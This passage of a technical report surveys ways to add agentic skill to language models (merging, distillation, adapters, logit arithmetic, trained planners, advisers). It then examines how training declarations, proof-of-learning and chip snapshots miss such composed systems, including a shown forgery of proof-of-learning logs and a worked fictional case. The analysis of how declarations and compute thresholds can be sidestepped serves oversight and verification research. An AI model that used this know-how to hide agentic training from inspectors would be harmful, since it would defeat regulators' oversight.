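Supervised fine-tuning produced 69% of the agent expert's total gain over the pre-trained model. The researchers add that agentic reinforcement learning could hardly have begun without it, because the pre-trained model barely produced valid tool calls and would have earned few useful rewards. All five experts started from the fine-tuned model, so an accurate declaration for that model would already list training on agentic examples.

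In both studies, training on another subject alone did little to improve tool use. In *To Mix or To Merge*, reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science or instructions changed the BFCL v3 score by less than a point. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the largest gain from another subject was 1.5 points, from the 4B coding adapter.

The studies disagree about whether combined models outperform an agent expert. In *To Mix or To Merge*, TIES, distillation and joint training all beat the agent expert, by 1.6 to 2.6 points. Merging the agent expert with only the coding expert raised its score from 59.14 to 62.28. The researchers conclude that learning other subjects can improve tool use if the model also learns from tool-use tasks. Wu and colleagues' combined models mostly matched their agent expert or fell short of it, and the largest improvement was 0.7 points.

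The difference may come from the starting models, or it may be noise. *To Mix or To Merge* used one attempt per BFCL v3 question, while Wu and colleagues used 32. It also chose TIES as the best merging method based on its average score on the same tests. For Wu and colleagues' full 4B experts, TIES scored 65.9 on BFCL v3, six points below task arithmetic.

The jointly trained model was much worse than the merged model at judging its own reasoning. *To Mix or To Merge* tested whether each model could tell if its written reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer, without seeing that answer. Averaged over four subjects, the agent expert scored 91.1, the merged model 82.3 and the jointly trained model 58.1. The paper suggests that the agent expert learned to check its work because it had to respond to the results of its tool calls. Each model judged its own attempts, so the material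 differed between models, and the test used only one prompt wording. Still, the gap between the merged and jointly trained models is much larger here than in any of their tool-calling scores, which suggests that models with similar scores can differ in how well they notice mistakes.

### What each route costs

The table gives the computing used in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. The two studies may have used different chips, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

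| Training | Wu and colleagues, 4B | Wu and colleagues, 8B | *To Mix or To Merge*, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent expert alone | 700 | 997 | 2,271 |
| All five experts | 5,220 | 4,670 | 15,779 |
| Distillation step | 741 | 899 | 1,452 |
| Five experts plus distillation | 5,960 | 5,569 | 17,230 |
| Joint training | 3,042 | 3,138 | 10,051 |

Joint training took 58% to 67% as much compute as training five separate experts. *To Mix or To Merge* reports its saving as 58.3%, but that figure is joint training's compute as a share of the compute for separate training plus distillation. The share is 64% if the developer merges the weights instead of distilling.

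Part of the saving in compute comes from when the researchers stopped training. Wu and colleagues ran joint training for 800 steps and each expert for 300, or 1,500 across all the experts. *To Mix or To Merge* used 1,000 steps for joint training and 400 for each expert. It also tested experts trained for 200 steps each, so that both routes used 1,000 steps in total. Joint training then scored 60.74 on BFCL v3, compared with 56.14 for the merged model, and led by about four points on average over nine tests. If each expert's GPU-hours are proportional to its steps, the shorter expert runs still used less compute, about 7,900 GPU-hours in total compared with 10,051 for joint training.

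These comparisons assume that one developer does all the training. Once the experts exist, merging takes minutes and needs neither their training data nor a reward. A developer who already had experts for the other skills and wanted to add tool use would have to train only the agent expert, which took 13% to 21% of the computing for all five. If someone else had already released a compatible agent expert, the developer could skip that training too. Joint training therefore takes less computing when a developer is building every skill from the start, but separate training can take much less when adding one skill to an existing set.

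### Passing skill through outputs

Distillation combines experts without adding their weights. It trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, each expert teaches its own subject:

1. The student receives a task and writes its own attempt, including any tool calls.
2. The expert for that subject reads the attempt. At each point it gives the probabilities it would have assigned to the next token.
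3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the expert's.

"On-policy" means the student writes the text, so the expert can correct the student's own mistakes. In the off-policy version, the expert writes the solutions and the student imitates them.

Let sₜ be the text up to token t. If π_θ gives the student's probabilities for the next token and πᵢ gives the expert's, training minimises

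L(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL(π_θ(· | sₜ) ‖ πᵢ(· | sₜ)) ].

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Wu and colleagues estimated it from the token the student wrote, using log(student's probability / expert's probability). Suppose the student chose a tool with probability 0.5. If the expert's probability for that tool is 0.1, the result is log 5, or about 1.6, and training makes the choice less likely. If the expert's probability is 0.9, the result is about −0.6, and training makes it more likely.

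The formula uses the expert's probabilities but not its weights, so the student and the expert don't need matching weight matrices. They do need to divide text into the same tokens for their probabilities to be compared directly. The formula also contains no reward for completing a task. An accurate declaration of the student's training could therefore list the prompts and the expert as the teacher without mentioning agentic reinforcement learning, because that happened during the expert's training.

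An expert's feedback on every token carries far more information than one reward at the end. When Wu and colleagues tested distillation on mathematics and instruction following, it achieved at least 70% of its eventual gain in the first third of training, then levelled off near the experts' scores. The researchers argue that the experts' performance limits the student's, because the student learns to copy them and has no signal for doing better.

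The tool-use results don't fit a strict rule that a student can't outperform its expert. The distilled student in *To Mix or To Merge* beat its agent expert by 2.2 points, although that could be noise. The off-policy version also beat the expert, with a score of 60.12. A student that learns from several teachers might also gain a combination of strengths that no single teacher has.

Bian and colleagues provide better evidence for this, using checkpoints from a single training run instead of separate experts. Their best checkpoint could no longer solve some problems that earlier checkpoints could. Their distillation method, Agentic-OPD, repeatedly picks the checkpoint that solves the most problems the student misses. The student then learns only from its own failed attempts at problems where that checkpoint does better.

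After distillation, the 3-billion-weight search agent scored 45.4% and 37.9% on the two question sets, 1.7 points higher on each than the best merge of its checkpoints. Distillation also improved average results in four other kinds of task, including online shopping with up to 20 turns and simulated household tasks with up to 50. It can therefore improve behaviour over many steps, at least when the teachers come from the student's own training run.

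The student still forgot some things. On 2,000 questions, a 4-billion-weight student gained 60 correct answers and lost 45. For each of the 60, at least one earlier checkpoint had already answered correctly, so the student surpassed its individual teachers but did not exceed their combined ability.

### What a tool-calling score can't show

BFCL v3 gives a model a user's request and descriptions of the available functions. Some questions need a single call, while others are multi-turn conversations in which calls change the state of simulated applications such as a file system. The benchmark covers skills an agent needs, including choosing a function, filling in its inputs and keeping track of earlier results.

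The benchmark is a much weaker measure of whether a model can work alone for hours. It supplies the functions, and its simulated applications are simpler and more predictable than most real software. Its overall score also combines single calls with longer conversations, so the score can rise even when a model gets worse at one of them. Wu and colleagues' 4B base model scored 63.9 before any of their agentic training, but that score would be a misleading measure of how often the model could finish a long job.

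Agents with similar scores on short tasks can also differ widely on long ones, because small errors build up. If merging reduced an agent's reliability from 97% to 95% per step and every step had to succeed, its success rate on a fifty-step task would fall from 22% to 8%.

Training can even move the two measures in opposite directions. Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that operate phones and websites through their screens. While the team trained them on recorded tasks with a reward for each correct action, the share of correct actions kept rising, but the share of whole tasks completed peaked and then declined. The team added a stage of reinforcement learning in live environments to correct this. A match between merged and joint models on BFCL v3 is therefore weak evidence that they would perform equally well on long tasks.

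### How developers build agents from experts

Developers have used separate training for agents that do longer tasks. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 230-billion-parameter model that operates computers and phones and plays games. The team started with one fine-tuned model and ran reinforcement learning separately for finding information on websites, general web use, games and work with additional software tools. It then combined the resulting models by taking a weighted average of their parameters.

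The team said it avoided joint training because training across such different environments would be unstable and too expensive. In the two controlled comparisons, joint training was cheaper than training all the experts, but each comparison included only one agentic subject among five. Neither measured the cost of jointly training several kinds of agent that use different software and have very different task lengths.

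ByteDance says the merged model performs almost as well as the best specialist in each field, but gives no scores that compare them. Merging with weights that add up to one can dilute what each specialist learned, as happened with Wu and colleagues' averaged model, which kept only a quarter of the tool-use gain. The loss could have been smaller here, because agents that all operate screens may have more in common than an agent and a mathematics expert. The finished system, UI-TARS-2, completed 47.5% of tasks on OSWorld and 73.3% on AndroidWorld, and solved 68.7% of the software problems in SWE-Bench when it could use additional tools. These scores show that a developer can build a capable agent this way, but not how much merging reduced performance.

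Ant Group did measure the loss. It trained three specialists, for locating items on a screen, using websites and using phones. The team wanted a single model that would be simple to deploy, without the computing cost of training one on all three subjects from scratch. For its 30-billion-weight model, the report compares two ways of merging:

| Test | Before merging | Weighted average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
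| ScreenSpot-Pro, locating items on screen | 71.0 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| AndroidWorld, phone tasks | 75.5 | 73.2 | 77.6 |

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so the apparent gain from TIES is only two or three tasks, and it is safer to conclude that merging did little harm to phone use. The AndroidWorld result is better evidence about multi-step tasks than a BFCL v3 score, but the team didn't train a joint model for comparison, so the claimed saving in computing is untested. All three specialists also started from a model already trained on large amounts of screen data, including navigation tasks. As with UI-TARS-2, merging combined agents that shared earlier agentic training and didn't turn a non-agentic model into an agent.

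Some developers combine experts through distillation. Wu and colleagues cite MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 as examples of multi-teacher distillation. *To Mix or To Merge* also lists GLM-4.5 among models whose developers trained separately by domain and then combined the results. Its researchers guess that developers like distillation because it lets them adjust each teacher's influence during training, but they don't attribute this reason to the developers. They list DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as models whose developers chose joint training.

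In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe Command A, a Cohere model, as a weighted average of separately trained experts. They argue that this lets teams work in parallel and adjust the balance of skills later without retraining. They also warn that merged models may behave inconsistently and often need further training, but give no measurements for either point.

ByteDance also tested joint training on a small scale. It trained one agent to find information either through the screen alone or with additional software tools, and another through the screen alone, using the same total batch size. The jointly trained agent did better on screen-only tasks despite training on half as much screen-only data. The team concludes that joint training transfers skill between the two ways of working more directly than merging does, but requires more training resources. In this test,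 agentic tasks helped one another during training. The controlled comparisons could hardly detect this benefit because each included only one agentic subject.

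## Can agentic skill be attached while the model runs?

Merging and distillation both produce a new set of weights. A developer can instead leave the base model's stored weights unchanged and attach the skill at run time. The attached part may be an adapter, a side model that shifts the base model's output scores, or a small trained planner that calls the base model as a tool. Adapters and planners have both improved agents this way. Shifting scores has worked for instruction following, mathematics and, less well, code, but researchers have tested it mainly on single answers rather than on agentic tasks.

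### One base model, many adapters

An adapter has the same effect whether the developer folds it into the weights or keeps it separate, so the results under "Can agentic skill be trained into a small adapter?" apply here too. The difference is in how the server uses it. If xᵢ is the input that request i sends to one layer, the server computes

yᵢ = Wxᵢ + (α/r)Bᵢ(Aᵢxᵢ).

W is the same for every request, so the server can compute Wxᵢ for a whole batch at once. It then adds the correction from each request's adapter, which takes little extra computation because the adapter has few weights. One request in the batch might use an adapter for tool use, another an adapter for summarising contracts, and a third no adapter.

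Li and colleagues' review of LoRA gives the storage for N adapters as N·Sₐ + S_b, where Sₐ is the size of one adapter and S_b the size of the base model. The harder problem is getting the right adapter into GPU memory in time. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a server that fetches an adapter from storage when a request needs it, without holding up other requests, and moves adapters off the GPU to make room. It served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from a single A100 GPU. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that can serve thousands of adapters from one machine. CaraServe starts processing a request on the CPU while the adapter is still loading, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025).

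In the simplest arrangement, the request names the adapter to use. A router can also choose, as in Mind Lab's Macaron models with their four adapters, and an agent can switch adapters in the middle of a task. Zhou and colleagues tested a method that switches this way, MoRAgent, which has separate adapters for reasoning, carrying out actions and summarising. With MoRAgent, the 4-billion-weight model completed 60.1% of AppWorld's Test-N tasks and the 9-billion-weight model completed 69.1%, about seven and eight points more than with a single plain adapter. Splitting the skill therefore helped, but it isn't essential, since the team's own single adapter came within about a point of MoRAgent without switching.

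In these systems, the adapters learned the additional agentic skill. The frozen model supplied knowledge, language, most of the computation, and any agentic skill it already had. The same server and base file can handle one request as a question-answering model and the next as an agent, so whether the deployed model is agentic can depend on the request.

### Adding a small model's scores

A language model picks each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then turns the scores into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, intervene between these two steps. They take two versions of a small model, one tuned and one untuned, and add the difference in their scores to those of a large base model:

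s = s_base + (s_tuned − s_untuned).

This is the same subtraction that produces a task vector, applied to outputs instead of weights. The large and small models can therefore differ in size and ancestry, but they need the same vocabulary.

Suppose a model is about to choose between calling a tool and answering directly, and no other token is likely.

| Model | Score for "call tool" | Score for "answer" | Chance of calling the tool |
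|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 27% |
| Small model, tuned | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| Small model, untuned | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Combined | 1.0 + 3.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 | 2.0 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 82% |

Tuning multiplied the small model's odds of calling the tool by about twelve, and the formula multiplies the base model's odds by the same factor. The base model still influences the choice. If its score for "answer" had been 6.0 instead of 2.0, the formula would have raised the chance of a tool call only from under 1% to about 8%.

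Liu and colleagues used pairs of 7-billion-weight models to steer Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights. These are the results for the 70-billion-weight model. The two GSM8K rows differ in how the small model was tuned. AlpacaFarm measures how well a model follows open-ended instructions.

| Test | 70B base | Small tuned model alone | Combined | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
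| GSM8K, tuned for chat | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| GSM8K, tuned for word problems | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| CodexEval, programming | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000, programming | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

The paper reports that the method closed an average of 88% of the gap between the base model and Meta's own chat model across five measures. In that comparison it closed only 53% of the gap in mathematics, and on the two programming tests it closed about 30%. On DS-1000, the small code model did better without the large model. The researchers suspect that extra general pre-training doesn't help once a model has specialised in a field. The same limit might apply to a small model trained to act.

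The small model tuned for word problems had learned to write its final answer after four hash signs. The large models had never learned this format, but the combined models used it in more than 99.7% of their answers. Tool calls also have a strict format, so a small tuned model could probably impose it on a large model in the same way.

Later work extended the method to long reasoning. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model to steer Qwen2.5-32B, a model 21 times as large. They first reported a relative gain of 26% over four sets of mathematics problems, which would raise a score of 50% to 63%, but a later version of the paper gives 21.5%. In a test where the small model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the relative gain was 13%. *RAST* (2025) uses a similar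 method that multiplies the difference by a strength λ, and describes it as activating reasoning ability that the large model already has.

*Universal Reasoner* (2025) needs no untuned small model. It uses reinforcement learning to train a module whose scores can be added directly to those of a frozen model, and a developer can add the scores of several modules at once. Differences in vocabulary are also less of an obstacle than they were. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) presents a way to combine predictions byte by byte, which lets a pair of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion weights each steer Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different developer. The combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model. Common ancestry seems to matter much less here than it does for task vectors, which depend on it heavily.

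None of this work shows whether a side model can supply agentic skill. Making tool calls more likely is only part of that skill, and it may not require a trained side model. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that a single direction in an instruction-tuned model's internal signals controls how often it calls tools. Strengthening the signal in that direction raised accuracy on general knowledge questions from 29% to 56%, and the additional calls came on questions that the model couldn't answer from memory. The model received no further training, so it must already have been able to use the tool but called it too rarely. A similar gain from score arithmetic in an instruction-tuned model could have the same explanation. A convincing test would need a large model that had never learned to use tools, and tasks long enough to require recovering from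 errors.

### A trained planner that calls frozen models

A planner sends requests to the frozen model without changing its scores. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a shift in 2025 from training simple search tools to training "subagents" that plan and coordinate over several turns on behalf of a frozen model.

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight planner, Orchestrator-8B, from Qwen3-8B. In each of up to 50 turns, the planner reasons about the task, calls one tool and reads the result. Its tools include web search, a program that runs code, and other language models, such as a 32-billion-weight coding model, a 72-billion-weight mathematics model and GPT-5. The team used GRPO to update only the planner's weights. Failed attempts received zero reward, while the reward for successful attempts also depended on cost, time and the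 user's preferences among the tools.

The table compares the planner with untrained alternatives on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, on FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning, and on τ²-Bench, which tests function calling. Costs are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

| Model in charge | What it can call | HLE (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (US cents) |
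|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | Basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |

The trained planner beat GPT-5 at less than a third of the cost. Its lead on τ²-Bench is doubtful, though, because OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 and the team could reproduce only 77.7%. GPT-5 did worse when it could call other models, apparently because it delegated too much work to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

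The first three rows show that giving the untrained Qwen3-8B access to the other models produced 80% to 85% of the total gain on each test. Reinforcement learning produced the rest and cut the cost by two-thirds.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Su and colleagues replaced the frozen models with ones that the planner had not seen in training, including Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. The planner's score fell from 37.1% to 22.0% on HLE and from 80.2% to 48.8% on τ²-Bench. Claude Opus 4.1 alone, with basic tools, had scored 19.8% and 46.0%. So on both tests the planner beat GPT-5 alone by two to three points with the original models, and Claude Opus 4.1 alone by a similar margin with the new ones. On FRAMES, however, the planner scored 73.8% with the new models, ten points more than Claude Opus 4.1 alone. On HLE and τ²-Bench, then, the planner had mainly learned to cheaply and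 sensibly use skill that the frozen models already had, including agentic skill.

### When the frozen parts are no stronger than the planner

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, come closer to isolating what a planner can learn. Their system, AgentFlow, has four modules, all built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. The planner reads the question and a running record of the work so far, sets a sub-goal and picks a tool.
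2. The executor runs the tool.
3. The verifier checks the result and decides whether the record now holds enough to answer the question. If it doesn't, control returns to the planner.
4. The generator writes the final answer.

Training changed only the planner's weights. Every decision the planner made during an attempt received the same reward, which depended on whether the final answer was correct. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. The search column averages four tests, the mathematics column three and the science column two.

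| System | Search | GAIA | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone | 15.5 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| Four modules, none trained | 47.2 | 17.2 | 31.7 | 56.5 |
| Four modules, planner trained | 57.3 | 33.1 | 51.5 | 63.5 |

On GAIA, a test for general assistants, arranging the untrained modules in a loop with tools added 14 points, and training the planner added another 16. The planner started from the same model as the frozen modules, so the second gain can't have come from using a stronger model. Search-R1, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained as a single search agent, scored 19.1%.

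The trained planner also handled failure better. In one example, the untrained system kept repeating the same error, while the trained planner tried a new approach after two failed attempts. It also learned which tools suit which questions. On a medical test, general web searches fell from 66% of its tool calls to 11%, and Wikipedia searches rose from none to 60%.

Li and colleagues tried other planners with the same three frozen modules. Over six tests, the untrained planner averaged 38.5%, an untrained GPT-4o about 44%, and the planner trained by reinforcement learning about 56%. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's plans lowered the planner's average to about 19%. In AppWorld, by contrast, adapters learned well from demonstrations. One possible reason for the difference is that the AppWorld demonstrations were all successful attempts, but Li and colleagues blame imitation itself, which doesn't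 prepare a planner to recover from its own mistakes.

In AgentFlow, the planner learned a good deal of agentic skill, and the frozen modules handled execution, checking and writing competently. This doesn't show that a planner can turn a non-agentic model into an agent, because all four modules were instruction-tuned and the frozen ones had to choose a tool's inputs and judge its results. The tasks were also fairly short. The system used about five turns per GAIA question, with a limit of ten.

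Others have built planners for more powerful models. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to write workflows of up to five steps for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models. Moonshot also used reinforcement learning to train the coordinating part of its Kimi K2.5 system. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot reports that this system can run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

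### Advisers

The small model can also advise while the large frozen model acts. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) trains a small model by reinforcement learning to write advice for the large model's prompt. The reward depends on the large model's output. A developer can train the adviser with a cheap model and use it with an expensive one. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) instead uses supervised fine-tuning on advice that would have turned the large model's failures into successes.

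In *AdviSD* (2026), the adviser follows the whole task and can stay silent. Over 13 responses in one booking task, it made six recommendations and stayed silent seven times. *Seer* (2026) applies the idea to research agents. Its single set of prediction and evaluation models can guide several different agents without retraining them.

Since the frozen model chooses and carries out the actions in these systems, it must already have some agentic skill. Advisers are therefore weaker evidence than AgentFlow's planner that a side model can supply that skill. But they require very little access to the frozen model. Loading an adapter requires the base model's weights or a host that accepts adapters. Score arithmetic requires the model's output scores, although Liu and colleagues updated GPT-3.5's knowledge of recent events using only the top five at each step. Using a planner or adviser requires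 only sending the model text and reading its reply, which any paying customer can do.

### Is it a model or a system?

A developer could correctly object that a frozen base model controlled by a planner is a system and not a model. The base model has learned nothing, and without the planner it behaves exactly as before. Its training declaration is still accurate. Su and colleagues say much the same when they locate the intelligence in "a composite system" instead of any single model.

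The objection is a problem for a rule that applies to individual models, because each part can comply while the combination does what the rule was meant to restrict. The base model may have been trained with enormous computing power but without agentic training, which the planner can supply using little computing. Su and colleagues trained their planner on 16 H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, those chips would need about 200 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations above which the former US executive order required developers to report to the federal government. Testing the planner by itself might not raise concern either, since the model it came from answered fewer than 5% of HLE questions with basic tools alone.

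The usual description of the training makes the base model even less visible. *E³-Orch* (2026), which trains another such planner, treats the frozen models as part of the environment in which the planner acts. This is a sensible way to set up the mathematics, but it gives a frontier model the same status as a website or a database. A developer who described the planner's training this way would be counting the system's most capable component as part of its environment.

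A rule about systems has the opposite problem, because it needs a definition of where a system ends. If an agent included every model it calls, no model could stay non-agentic for long, since anyone with access could write a program that calls it. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail would also count as agentic.

One way to decide which models count as part of an agent is to replace each one and measure how much the system's score drops. Using the untrained Qwen3-8B to direct Su and colleagues' system lowered its τ²-Bench score by 8 points, while changing the frozen models lowered it by 31. In AgentFlow, going back to the untrained planner halved the GAIA score. By this measure, the frozen models are clearly part of the first agent, and the planner is essential to the second. However, this test requires access to the whole system, and its parts may belong to different companies. The company that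 declared the base model may see only ordinary requests from a customer, and the customer who trained the planner may know nothing about how the base model was made.

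## What does a declaration tied to one training run leave out?

Researchers have proposed training declarations with records detailed enough for an inspector to repeat parts of the training and compare the results. But each record covers only one model's training, from its starting weights to its final weights. Even a perfectly verified declaration of the base model's training therefore leaves out an adapter that someone trains later, the step that merges it, and the resulting system.

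### Signed claims and proof-of-learning

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a record in which the developer lists the datasets, code, software, settings, chip type, and start and end times, along with a hash of the finished weights. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different string. The developer then signs the record. Anyone who receives the weights can confirm that the record belongs to that exact file, but the signature doesn't show that the record is true.

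In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) wanted evidence that training had taken place, both to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work that a developer had sent to other people's computers. During training, the developer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals and logs which examples went into each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.

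The verifier first checks where the starting weights came from, then ranks the changes between neighbouring checkpoints by size. For the largest changes, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the logged steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because chips introduce small numerical differences, so the verifier accepts the step if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

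where W is the logged checkpoint, W′ is the repeated one, d measures the distance between them and δ is the tolerance. Passing is evidence that the logged steps lead to these weights. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would cost at least as much as honest training.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was wrong. The team, which included all the original researchers, produced false logs that passed the check and took less computing than honest training. One weakness was the tolerance, δ. Nobody has a precise model of how numerical noise spreads through training, so a verifier can't choose a δ that reliably separates honest steps from false ones. Another weakness was checking only the largest changes, which gave a forger some influence over which steps the verifier repeated. The team concluded that a provably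 secure version would need a better theory of how neural networks train.

### Training transcripts

A regulator needs to know what data produced a model, and a developer might spend more than the cost of the original training to hide it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, take on this harder problem. Their training transcript contains the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier works through it in four steps:

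1. Check that the last checkpoint is the model the developer has presented.
2. Compute a random seed from hashes of the whole dataset, and check that the starting weights and the order of the data both follow from that seed.
3. Run quick tests on a small sample of the data from each stretch of training.
4. Repeat any suspicious stretches, plus a few random ones, and compare the results.

The seed stops a developer from picking a convenient starting point or arranging the data to steer the training, because any change to the dataset gives a different seed. The quick tests rely on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen. For an example x and weights W, Choi and colleagues measure memorisation as

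M(x, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on x.

This should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on x. It did so in a 124-million-weight GPT-2 and in public models with up to a billion weights. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any parts of training the verifier repeats.

These tests are better at confirming that the developer used the declared data than at ruling out other data, since a verifier can't test for memorisation of text they have never seen. In a simulation, repeating a stretch of training revealed undeclared data even when that data made up only 5% of the stretch. But Choi and colleagues warn that their method would miss small amounts of undeclared data added in only a few stretches, and they describe it as a set of heuristics with no proof of security.

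Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close this gap by recording every update. Their software fingerprints the weights before and after each update and adds the fingerprints, with a hash of the data, to a signed log that the developer can't edit without invalidating it. During training, a companion program on the developer's computers repeats randomly chosen updates to check that they follow the declared procedure. A verifier can then check the finished log with little effort. In a run with a 2-billion-weight model, the largest they tested, the system made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. *OVIG* (2026) also describes a check that repeats sampled intervals along a training path that the parties fix in advance. Even so, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates both proof-of-learning and transcript checks as needing more research and development.

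All of these methods test only whether a run happened as the developer declared it, so better proofs would not solve the problem of composition.

### Weight snapshots from chips

Inspectors also can't detect an undeclared run from a transcript. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes collecting evidence from the chips. At random moments, software built into a chip pauses the chip's work, copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory and stores a hash of the copy. The developer keeps the copy and a transcript of the run. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcripts of the runs that produced them.

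A hash shows that a chip once held particular weights. Even part of a model contains millions of numbers or more, so two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. The transcript records how the weights were produced. A registry of who owns each chip supports the wider claim that no large run is missing. An inspector could use this evidence to check rules about computing and data, including the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning.

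Smaller training runs are much harder to catch. Shavit assumes that each chip takes about one snapshot every ten days, and that inspectors want a 90% chance of finding a run within 30 days of its end. For a company with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 60 inspections a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, 771 for a run of about 10²⁵, and 24,300 for a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3.1 × 10²³. Shavit therefore aims the scheme at large runs and says it does not cover small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing large models.

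### A fictional case

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text and declares this run, A, in full. Run B then trains a rank-32 agentic adapter by reinforcement learning on 10,000 workplace tasks. Step C merges the adapter into the base, and D is the system the developer deploys. The hashes below are made up, and the next part of this section explains the computing figure for B.

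| Field | A's declaration | Record of run B | Record of step C | What is true of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 15 trillion tokens of text | 10,000 tasks and the model's attempts at them | None | Learned from the data in A and B |
| Reward | None | Whether the task ended in the right state | None | Learned from B's reward |
| Compute (operations) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹¹ | About 7.2 × 10²³ in total |
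| Weight hash | 3f9c | b07e, for the adapter file | 91d4, for the merged file | 91d4 |

Every entry in A's declaration is still true after the merge. Run A used no reward, and its final weights have the hash 3f9c. But someone who read the declaration as a description of D would wrongly conclude that D had never had agentic training. B's record documents the agentic training, and only C's record connects B to D.

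The compute row would mislead even an inspector who had all three records. Run B adds about 0.2% to the total, so D looks almost the same as A by this measure. The reward is far more informative because it shows what kind of behaviour the training encouraged.

If the inspector hashes D's weights, the result is 91d4 instead of the declared 3f9c. D also fails the first step of Choi and colleagues' protocol because it isn't the last checkpoint in A's transcript, and Liu and Sharma's verifier rejects it because its weights don't appear in the log. But none of these checks identifies the cause of the mismatch. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware also changes its hash, as does a routine safety update. Mismatches would therefore be common, and useful mainly if developers were required to explain them.

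If the developer instead skips step C and attaches the adapter at run time, D consists of two files, 3f9c and b07e. An inspector who checks the base model's file gets the declared hash and correctly concludes that nobody has changed the base. The same would happen if D used a separate planner or a side model that adjusts the base's output scores. To notice the addition, the inspector would have to check every set of weights the system uses.

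Chip snapshots could help reveal an attached adapter. Shavit suggests they could cover models in use as well as in training. A chip running D would hold the adapter's weights next to the base model's, and A's transcript could account for only the base model's. However, the chip's software would have to recognise which parts of memory hold weights, and Shavit describes this as an obstacle because different programs put them in different places.

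### How much computing does the adapter run take?

The figure for B comes from Wu and colleagues, whose agent expert with 8 billion weights took 997 GPU-hours. They changed all the weights in that run, but they say LoRA mainly saves memory and not time, because the model spends most of each step generating its attempts. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the total is

997 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

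That is about 7,000 times smaller than 10²⁵. Shavit thinks an agency about the size of the world's nuclear inspectorate could monitor training runs at or above 10²⁵.

The assumed speed, 40% of the peak Shavit gives for an H100 chip, is probably too high here because Wu and colleagues used Nvidia H20 chips. These are slower at this kind of work, with a peak of roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Even at full speed throughout, the chips would have performed only about 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly 19,000 times fewer than 10²⁵.

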